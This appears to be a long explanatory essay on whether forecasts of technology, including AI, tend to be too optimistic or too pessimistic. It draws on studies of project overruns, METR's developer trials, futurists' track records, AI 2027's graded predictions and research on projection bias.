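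Large projects overrun too, though the reasons are less clear. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than estimated when the decision to build was made. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues thought that honest mistakes would have shrunk over that time, and concluded that promoters were lying to get projects approved. If they are right, these overruns are poor evidence of optimism.

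Overruns can also appear when nobody is lying or too optimistic. If two proposed bridges would each cost £100 million, engineers might estimate one at £80 million and the other at £120 million, so the errors cancel out. The government picks the one with the lower estimate, which then overruns by 25%. A study of finished bridges alone would find that estimates were too low, because the overestimated bridge never got built. This wouldn't explain the honours students' overruns, because they all had to write their theses.

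The average cost overrun understates the risk of computer projects. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 of them and found an average overrun of 27%, which many companies could absorb. But one project in six exceeded its budget by 200% on average. A manager who added 27% to every budget would cover the average overrun but still be unprepared for the projects most likely to ruin the company.

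### Starting from how similar projects went

Reference-class forecasting is meant to correct the planning fallacy by making planners look at past results first. Kahneman and Tversky suggested the basic idea in the 1970s, and Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for governments. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, measures how far each one missed its plan, and uses the spread of those misses to adjust the new plan.

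As an invented example, suppose that a company expects to build a new billing system in 10 months. It finds ten comparable systems and divides the time that each one took by the time its planners had allowed. In order, the results are

0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2, 4.0

The middle of this list is 1.4, halfway between the fifth and sixth results, so the company has about an even chance of finishing within 14 months. If it can accept only a one-in-five chance of being late, it should use the eighth result, 1.8, and allow 18 months. The last project on the list took four times as long as planned, so even 18 months might be far too short. The company should change these figures only if it has strong evidence that its project differs from the others. A plan that seems better is weak evidence, because the planners of the other ten probably thought theirs were better too.

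An early use of the method shows that it can raise a cost estimate and still leave it too low. In 2004, consultants reviewed a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a basic cost of £255 million. Based on past rail projects, they estimated that the budget needed an extra 40% for an even chance of avoiding an overrun, or 57% to cut the risk to one in five. Adding 57% gave £400 million, compared with the promoters' £320 million, which included their own allowance for surprises. The city later changed the scheme, and in 2014 it opened a single line for £776 million. The plans differ too much for an exact comparison, but the final cost was almost twice even the cautious forecast.

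Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, tested the method on real projects and found that it predicted both cost and time better than the usual alternatives. Such tests use projects whose outcomes are already known, so they show that the arithmetic works when good records exist, but they can't show what happens when managers know about the extra money. Managers may simply spend it, and promoters who expect officials to add 40% may cut their first estimate to compensate.

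The choice of reference class can also hide optimism, as when a promoter leaves out a disastrous project because it was "different". A new technology may also have nothing closely comparable, so the method is most reliable for common projects such as roads and least reliable for unprecedented ones, whose planners may need it most.

### Betting on technology

Students and railway promoters might be optimistic about anything they were doing, so to show optimism about technology itself, researchers need to hold a project's prospects fixed and change only whether it seems technological. Clark, Robert and Hampton (2016) tried to do this in three studies in *The Technology Effect*. They think people associate technology with success because successful inventions become famous and failed ones are forgotten, the same kind of selective memory that makes famous forecasts misleading.

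The first study had 147 students in two groups. The 63 students in one group made six decisions about dividing an imaginary $100,000 between a savings certificate paying 5% and a stock with an expected return of 6.5%. The stocks had identical odds, but half had labels such as nanotechnology or aerospace and half had labels such as restaurants or insurance. The students put 43% of their money into the technology stocks and 39% into the others.

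Students who saw graphs of strong past growth accounted for almost all of the difference, putting 46% into technology and 38% into the other stocks. Students who saw flat graphs put in 41% and 39%. The remaining 84 students divided a sum among ten industries at once and gave 60% to the five technology industries, though the paper doesn't report whether they were told that all ten had the same prospects.

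These results show that a label changes how people invest, but not which investments were mistaken. All the stocks had a better expected return than the savings certificate, so the students may have had too much faith in nanotechnology or too little in restaurants.

In the second study, 143 students imagined working for a company that mined thorium, a metal. Each belonged to a fictitious group of five and asked for a share of next year's supply. If the group asked for more than there was, nobody got anything. Otherwise, each student received sweets in proportion to their request. A large request therefore suggested confidence that the supply would grow. The researchers varied the chance of growth and its cause: swarm robots (an unfamiliar technology), solar power (a familiar one) or ordinary variation in mining.

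| Cause of any growth in supply | Average request with a 20% chance of growth | Average request with a 50% chance of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm robots | 14.6 | 25.7 |
| Solar power | 15.9 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary variation | 17.2 | 17.4 |

Students asked for much more in only one of the six conditions, when robots had an even chance of increasing the supply. When the robots had only a 20% chance, students asked for slightly less than in any other condition. Solar power made no clear difference. Clark and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar technology makes people optimistic when something else also suggests success.

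Other results from the study complicate that conclusion. Averaged over both probabilities, the gap between robots and solar power is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the other direction. In a pilot survey, students rated swarm robots much less likely to succeed than solar power (2.4 against 4.6 out of 5). The researchers argue that this makes their result stronger, because the effect had to overcome low expectations. But it also means that students were not hopeful about the unfamiliar technology when asked directly.

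The third study measured how quickly students sorted words on a computer. They were faster when technology shared a key with words for success than with words for failure. This was true of 58 of the 60 students who sorted industries and 49 of the 53 who sorted objects. The effects were medium-sized (0.68 and 0.53, where 0.5 is medium). However, the technological objects included lasers and satellites, while the others included soap and bricks. Students might link lasers with success because lasers are more exciting than bricks, without expecting any particular laser to work.

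All the participants were students, and the first two studies used imaginary decisions. None of the three studies compared expectations with how real technologies turned out. The studies support a technology effect in the narrow sense that a technological label can make people bet more on success, at least when other signs are good.

### Learning to use something new

People can also be too pessimistic about new products once they have tried them. In *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011) asked 48 people to trace a star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror. Before trying it, they expected to complete 8.5 stars in the first five-minute round, but they completed 5.8. After two minutes of practice, they expected to complete only 7.9 stars in the fourth round, but they completed 17.3.

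The same thing happened with the unfamiliar Dvorak keyboard layout. One group expected to type about 32 words in the first round and typed 17. They then predicted just under 20 for the next round and typed nearly 22. People who made no prediction before starting were also too pessimistic afterwards, so the pessimism wasn't merely an overcorrection for an embarrassing first guess. In another experiment, one round of typing lowered the average price that students put on the keyboard from $8.30 to $6.58.

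Warning people about both mistakes hardly helped. It made no clear difference in an experiment on folding T-shirts, and in a second mirror experiment it slightly reduced the early overconfidence but not the later pessimism. Billeter and colleagues think people who find a task slow and tiring can't imagine it becoming automatic, so they assume they will stay as clumsy as they are now.

The early overconfidence may depend on the choice of task. Drawing in a mirror is harder than it looks, so people are bound to overestimate themselves at first, and a task that looked harder than it was might produce the opposite error. The later pessimism is harder to explain this way, because by then people had tried the task. Buyers of a new tool may likewise expect too much of it on the first day and too little by the end of the week, so a survey could find either error depending on when it was conducted.

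### Developers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared people's expectations of an AI tool with its measured effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

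The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% reduction. AI actually increased their time by 19%, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 40%.

Like the study of honours theses, this trial compares forecasts with results, so the objection to Weinstein's method doesn't apply. People who weren't judging their own work made the same mistake. Economists and machine-learning experts, who could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. The planning fallacy concerns people's own plans, so it doesn't easily explain their error. They may have relied on earlier experiments in which AI had saved a lot of time on simpler, artificial tasks. That would have been a reasonable starting point, which makes their error weaker evidence of bias.

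The developers' belief that they had worked faster is harder to explain. People tracing stars soon lowered their expectations because they could count the stars. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI, so nothing corrects a false impression. The slowdown appeared only when the researchers compared the developers' self-reported times for the two sets of tasks. Such times are less reliable than measured ones, though, and 16 people are a small sample.

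Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might still help in other settings. These programmers knew their projects unusually well, the projects had high standards, and only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. They also used AI tools from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

METR's next trial, which began in August 2025, suggested instead that AI saved developers time. In *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR estimated that AI reduced the time needed by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR also considered them unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.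 If AI helped most with those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

If the returning developers did save 18%, the 24% saving that developers forecast in the first trial would be only slightly too high for the newer tools. A mistaken belief about a technology can become roughly true as the technology improves. The first trial is therefore poor evidence that developers overrate AI now, but still good evidence that feeling faster is an unreliable measure of speed.

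### One's own job and other people's

In surveys about AI and work, people often expect more change for others than for themselves. In *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (2016), the Pew Research Center reported that 65% of Americans expected robots and computers to be doing much of the work humans do within 50 years, but 80% of workers expected their own kind of job to still exist then. In a later Pew survey, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), 62% of American adults expected AI to have a major effect on workers in general over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major effect on themselves. About a third expected AI to hurt workers in general more than it helped them, and 15% expected this for themselves.

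This looks like Weinstein's optimism applied to AI, but it has the same weakness, because every answer could be correct. Suppose that AI transforms 28% of jobs and barely affects the rest. Most people would call that a major effect on workers in general, yet 72% of workers would be right to expect no major effect on themselves. The later survey also included retired people, who have no jobs to lose, and many people who will retire within 20 years.

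A better survey would ask people in one occupation, such as radiologists, to estimate their own chance of losing their job to AI within five years and the percentage of all radiologists who will lose theirs. Even then, a small gap between the two estimates could appear without any optimism, as in the medical test example. To find out whether the radiologists were too hopeful about themselves, researchers would have to wait five years and count how many had lost their jobs.

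## Whether technology forecasts have been too optimistic

Researchers have checked hundreds of older technology forecasts against what happened. Their findings depend partly on whether the forecasts were about arrival (when a technology will work), adoption (how many people will use it) or benefit (what good it will do them). For example, someone who predicted success on all three for the software that American clinics used to read mammograms would have been right about arrival and adoption but wrong about benefit.

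### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists score the list for his 2002 paper, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Coefficient Giving later reviewed the same forecasts and considered Albright's method reasonable.

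Albright divided the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication succeeded, compared with less than about 50% in each of the other fields. He suggests this is because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. The economist John Kay, looking back at the same book, notes that its predictions of artificial moons to light cities and undersea colonies haven't come true. He writes that someone extending the trends of the 1960s would have expected far too much progress in transport, materials and medicine, and too little only in electronics. He adds that the predicted automated grocery stores are feasible, but people don't want them.

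These results suggest optimism, but the hit rate doesn't count important innovations that the forecasters failed to predict. Kahn and Wiener might have overlooked as many inventions as they wrongly predicted, and their list would still look optimistic. However, they called all 100 innovations very likely. If that meant a chance of at least 80%, about 80 or more should have appeared, and bad luck can't easily explain a shortfall of more than 30.

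Who scores the forecasts also matters. Andy Hines, a futurist, writes on his blog Hinesight that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to be exactly right 78% of the time and badly wrong only 3%. Hines found the assessment by Albright's eight reviewers sobering by comparison.

Older predictions did about as badly as Kahn and Wiener's. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared half a century of American predictions with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts in a subject did no better than anyone else. Predictions that things would stay the same were right about as often as predictions of change. This is some evidence against the idea that forecasters generally expect too much, because predictions of change should then have failed more often.

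### Right about the technology, wrong about the date

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts that named a year, taken from government documents and other sources. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so an event predicted in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though their allowed range of years was wider.

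Fye and colleagues report that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is better evidence about optimism than a hit rate, because it distinguishes early forecasts from late ones. However, a technology that still hasn't arrived has no arrival date to compare with the forecast, so nobody can calculate the error. If many of the failed forecasts were about such technologies, the even split among the rest would hide some optimism.

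Fye and colleagues examined nine features of forecasts, and only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference. Carie Mullins, a co-author, had done a related study for the American defence secretary's office in 2012. She found that extending measured trends gave more accurate dates than asking people's opinions, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

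Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result. They collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five writers of the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions they felt qualified to judge on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65, a pattern similar to the one Albright found.

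Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from how the studies counted successes. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if the technology had passed its final tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use anywhere in the world by 2020. Suppose someone in 1999 predicted a new kind of drone for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as a success, but under Fye's rule it would fail because the drone had to appear between late 2013 and early 2026. Forecasters who are bad at predicting when a technology will arrive can therefore still be good at predicting whether it will eventually work.

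Kott and Perconti also left out vague predictions, and they acknowledge that they did not count technologies the forecasters failed to foresee. A few predictions were negative, such as one that laser weapons would not be available, but most claimed that something would exist. As with Albright's list, they could therefore detect mostly excessive optimism, and they found fairly little of it. The judges and both researchers worked for the Army, which funds long-range research and might want to believe that such research can be planned.

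### Why two reviews of futurists disagree

Holden Karnofsky, who argues that transformative AI could make this the most important century in history, wanted to know whether long-range predictions deserve any trust. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought hard about technologies somewhat like AI and were not famous merely for having been right. Arb spent about eight weeks searching their work. Clarke's hit rate was similar to Asimov's, and Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, concluded that the three had done about as well as a reasonably thoughtful person might do at a random task.

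The programmer Dan Luu disagreed, and in *Futurist predictions* he judged the futurists' overall record to be bad. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku a hit rate of 3%, the software engineer Steve Yegge 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, and found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to score. He took the poor overall record as evidence against current attempts to predict humanity's problems decades ahead.

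They were scoring different people, and vague predictions leave the scorer a lot of discretion. If 20 of a futurist's 100 predictions are clearly right, 40 are clearly wrong and 40 are arguable, a scorer can get a hit rate of 60% by counting the arguable ones as right, 33% by leaving them out, or 20% by counting them as wrong. In 1949, for instance, Heinlein predicted space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as wrong, and a reader objected. Heinlein was right if he meant that someone would go into space, which happened in 1961, but wrong if he meant that ordinary people would. Gavin Leech, one of Arb's scorers, writes that he often smirked at an old claim before realising that it had come true under another name.

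They also disagree about what counts as a good record. Karnofsky set no fixed threshold for "fine", and his case for taking transformative AI seriously needs only a record that isn't hopeless. A hit rate means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were. Caplan scored 100% mostly by making cautious predictions and betting against other people's bold ones. Someone who bet against Kaku's predictions would also have had an excellent record, because most of them failed.

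Neither set of hit rates shows whether the errors were mostly optimistic or pessimistic. Luu writes that Toffler assumed rapid progress would continue and often called a trend important just before it stopped. This suggests optimism about the pace of change, but it is only Luu's judgement of a single futurist.

### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, is usually credited with saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. One explanation is that people imagine steady growth, while the use of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few new users remain.

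Suppose that everyone will eventually use a new device and that the share of people using it after t years is

100% / (1 + e^(−(t − 10)/2))

where e is about 2.718. This curve passes 50% in the tenth year and almost reaches 100% in the twentieth. Someone who correctly expects nearly everyone to have the device after 20 years, but imagines steady growth, would forecast 5 percentage points a year.

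| Year | Straight-line forecast | S-shaped outcome | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2% | +8 |
| 5 | 25% | 8% | +17 |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 15 | 75% | 92% | −17 |
| 18 | 90% | 98% | −8 |

The forecaster overestimates the device for the first ten years and underestimates it for most of the next ten, in line with Amara's law. In year 5 the device looks like a failure even though it is exactly on course.

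The pattern appears only because this forecaster knew where the curve would end. A person who extended the growth of the first five years, about 1.4 points a year, would forecast about 15% for year 10. The true figure is 50%, and later forecasts on that line would also be too low. A person who extended the growth of year 10, when it is fastest, would expect everyone to have the device by year 14, but only 88% do. Straight-line thinking can therefore produce optimism, pessimism or one followed by the other, depending on when people draw the line. The consultancy Arthur D. Little similarly points out that when growth is steep, a small error in fitting the curve can become a large one later.

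Amara's law is a rule of thumb, and none of the scoring studies above was designed to test it. A proper test would need forecasts of the same technology's effects over several time horizons, with a definition of "short run" chosen beforehand. The existing evidence fits the law poorly. Kahn and Wiener forecast 33 years ahead, which is surely the long run, and expected too much in most fields. Fye and colleagues found no bias in either direction.

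The closest support comes from an informal source, a forum post by someone who had read many old predictions. *Futurism's Track Record* reports the impression that educated people greatly underestimate what will become possible, while futurists judge this better but expect it too soon. This resembles Amara's law, except that Amara attributed these opposite mistakes to the same people rather than to two groups.

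### Early dates for human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence, some of them from the early decades of computing. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Their paper became known for finding that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, but in 2016 the research group AI Impacts traced that finding to a spreadsheet error.

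Many of the dates once predicted for human-level AI have passed, and all of those were too early. This is weaker evidence of optimism than it seems, because until human-level AI exists, only predictions that expected it too soon can be proved wrong. If someone predicted in 1970 that it would arrive in 2100, and it arrives in 2030, that prediction will have been 70 years too pessimistic, but no list of failed predictions compiled today would include it.

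In AI Impacts surveys of researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, forecasts of full automation depended heavily on the question asked. Some researchers were asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. In 2016, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would reach the task milestone within 45 years and the occupation milestone within 122 years. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the corresponding dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

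A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can do every job, so the two dates should be about the same. The word "occupation" may have led some researchers to think about adoption, including customers who prefer a human nurse or priest, although the question was about feasibility. Whatever the cause, the difference in framing changed the forecast by 69 years. At least one of the dates must be badly wrong, but we can't yet tell which, and a writer can choose between them to make researchers sound excited or sceptical.

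Two detailed forecasts are now old enough to check in part, and both expected some progress too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive, based on how much computing power it would need and how quickly that would become affordable. In a retrospective quoted in comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander found that she had predicted spending and the price of computing quite well, but had assumed that better methods would make computing go 30% further each year, when the real improvement was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 4 and about 240.

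In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then an AI researcher, forecast how the next five years would go. He expected AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. Both happened sooner, in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. However, he was too quick to expect AI to affect society, since the rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not happen.

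### Forecasts of recent AI progress

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts both gave low probabilities to results that AI systems soon achieved on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The institute has concluded from recent results that the median expert on its newer panel is also underestimating progress.

People who already expected rapid progress did better at forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 survey respondents, mostly followers of an AI newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

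| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
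| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

These enthusiasts showed no sign of exaggerating overall in their benchmark forecasts, which were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, clearly too low on two and too high on one. Faulty questions in SWE-bench Verified may account for part of the overestimate. On Cybench, some had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, so their mistake was as much about companies as about AI.

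The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk from medium to high, which it did. One event can't show that 30% was too low, but Epoch AI adds that another study found that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people in this area.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found a similar ranking. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders overestimated it, though in his view only slightly, since what they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18. "Slightly" is lenient, because under Fye's rule a six-month forecast would have to come true within about four to eight months, so most of theirs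 would fail. Todd argued in a 2025 article that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he may be inclined to notice evidence of fast progress, though he also scores his own forecasts as too slow.

The most famous claims about AI have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and found only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a longer collection, also rates Musk's claim mostly false, along with a forecast giving a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium problems in 2025. But the ledger was built to collect the loudest predictions, so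 its 20% hit rate is a poor estimate of how accurate forecasters have been in general.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues included many numbers so that people could check them later, and they have graded their own predictions several times.

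*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by the scenario's creators at AI Futures Project, estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, something the scenario expected after 12 months would take about 18. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, and OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October rather than in June, as predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

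The 65% depends on how they combined the results. Averaging all 15 predictions gave 75%, but seven were about computing power, so they grouped the predictions by subject before averaging. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the increase may come from the change in what they counted.

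A pace of 65% overstates how optimistic the AI 2027 forecasters were, because the scenario follows a faster path than their middle forecast. They said that 2027 was their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AI will probably arrive later. However, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they began writing, which partly supports the opposite view.

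Their largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, which barely changed on the survey they had chosen. Their chapter "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, also had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects. By August they believed this had not happened. This forecast overestimated a rival's effort, as war framing would predict, but one error is not enough to establish a pattern.

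In November they changed direction. METR had reported that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as in earlier years (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large acceleration by November had been under 4% in even their most aggressive model, so on this measure people well known for expecting fast progress had underestimated it.

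Few outsiders can check that measure. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from their published report because it considered the material commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also depends on Anthropic for access.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches the opposite conclusion from figures that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The original scenario projected that AI could by now handle tasks more than 100 times longer. The comparison is partly unfair, because the scenario used the scale of METR's test problems, which are tidier than real work, and its creators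 had warned of a gap. Naam also adjusted the OpenAI figure himself. Still, a hundredfold gap is far larger than the tenfold one people had expected between the tests and real work.

METR and Naam could both be right. A company might speed up its research greatly by having AI complete thousands of 15-minute tasks, even if it can't trust AI with a month-long task. Whether AI 2027 was too optimistic then depends on whether one judges it by the length of the tasks AI can complete or by the speed of research.

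### Adoption and benefit

Forecasts of how widely people will use a technology have been scored much less than forecasts of when it will arrive. Kott and Perconti describe one project, TechCast, whose experts predict when 30% of people or organisations in industrial countries will have adopted a technology. For forecasts made ten years ahead, the dates varied by +3 or −1 years on average. This is impressive, but the project's founder reported the figures, and it isn't clear whether the plus sign means adoption came early or late.

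People have recently underestimated spending on AI. The $16 billion revenue forecast in Epoch AI's table was too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting point. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Investment analysts have also been raising their forecasts for the hardware that AI needs. S&P Global (2026) reports that between March and August they raised their estimate of the chipmaker Micron's 2027 revenue from its main type of memory by 50%, and compares this to the repeated increases for Nvidia in 2023. The 2027 results aren't known yet, so the new estimate may turn out to be too high.

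AI revenue is good evidence of adoption but weak evidence of benefit, because a company can pay for software that saves it no time. In METR's first trial, developers and outside experts expected the AI tools of early 2025 to save time, but the tools slowed the developers down.

Technology's effects on society seem the hardest to predict. Wise found that Americans between 1890 and 1940 were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than at predicting the technologies themselves. The recent forecasts of AI propaganda and public alarm were both too high, although the AI 2027 team suspects that its survey question missed a real change in public attention.

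Whether forecasts have been too high or too low therefore depends on the subject. Long-range forecasts of machines and materials have mostly been too optimistic, while forecasts of computing have been more accurate. Recent forecasts of AI's test scores and revenue have more often been too low, except those from company leaders and others making bold public claims. Early forecasts of AI's benefits and social effects have tended to be too high, but researchers have scored only a handful of these, far fewer than forecasts of benchmark results. Lowering every AI forecast to correct for "hype" would have made many recent forecasts of its abilities less accurate.

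## Changing the technology and leaving the world as it is

Forecasters have often predicted a machine correctly but misjudged how it would change people's lives. One possible reason is that they project the present, imagining the new machine in an otherwise unchanged world. A person may wrongly treat as fixed what people enjoy, who they are, how they live and work, how fast things change, or what kinds of mind can exist. Psychologists have tested some of these mistakes thoroughly and others hardly at all.

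Holding something fixed is a mistake only when the forecaster had good reason to expect it to change and ignored that reason.

### Getting used to things

People usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far, according to Loewenstein, O’Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They call this projection bias and describe it with a formula for the utility, or benefit, that a person expects from something in the future:

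predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will consume or experience, s is the state they will be in then, and s′ is the state they are in now. A state could be hunger, a mood or a habit. So u(c, s) is how much they will enjoy the thing, and u(c, s′) is how much they would enjoy it today. If α is 0, the person predicts their enjoyment correctly, and if α is 1, they expect their tastes to be exactly what they are today.

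Suppose that driverless cars make a woman nervous. A ride is worth 2 to her today on a ten-point scale, but it would be worth 9 after a month of regular use. If her α is 0.4, she predicts that it will be worth (0.6 × 9) + (0.4 × 2) = 6.2. She expects to like the rides more than she does now, but underestimates how much more. If a ride with a human driver is worth 7 to her, she will decide not to switch, although she would be happier if she did.

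Some of the clearest evidence comes from food choices. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either in the late afternoon, when they would probably be hungry, or just after lunch. Some were hungry when they chose, and others were full. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
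| Full now | 56% | 26% |

People whose hunger would stay the same had no change to predict, so their choices show what hungry and full people really want. Of these people, 78% of the hungry and 26% of the full chose the unhealthy snack. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should have matched the 26%, but 42% of them chose it. Their choices had moved 36 of the 52 percentage points from 78% to 26%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.3. For full people choosing for a hungry afternoon, α is about 0.4. These values are rough, because the share of people who pick a snack does not measure how much they enjoy it. People made these errors even though everyone has plenty of experience of being hungry.

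People seem to make the same mistake about slower changes. When patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later, those who then received a kidney guessed too high and those who didn't guessed too low. In another study, people expected changes over the next decade, such as a decline in sport fishing or more coffee shops, to affect their well-being more than other people said similar changes had over the past decade. If people treat technology the same way, they will exaggerate how happy or unhappy a new machine will make them in the long run, because they forget that they will get used to it. The typists who tried an unfamiliar keyboard made a related mistake when they assumed they would stay slow.

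People sometimes mispredict even the direction of a change. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people expect to get used to noise but tend to find it increasingly irritating. They also consider a single α too simple for general use, since a person may be good at imagining thirst but bad at imagining addiction. The formula is even harder to apply to a machine that nobody has used, because it requires the true future utility, which nobody knows.

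### Expecting to stay the same person

People may also expect too little change in their own character. In the first study of *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 7,519 adults to complete a short personality questionnaire about themselves. The adults then completed it again, randomly assigned to answer either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared 18-year-olds' predictions for the next decade with 28-year-olds' memories of the last one, and so on up to ages 58 and 68.

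At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. Further studies found the same gap for values and for preferences such as favourite music. The researchers called this the end of history illusion, because people seemed to think they had finally become who they would always be.

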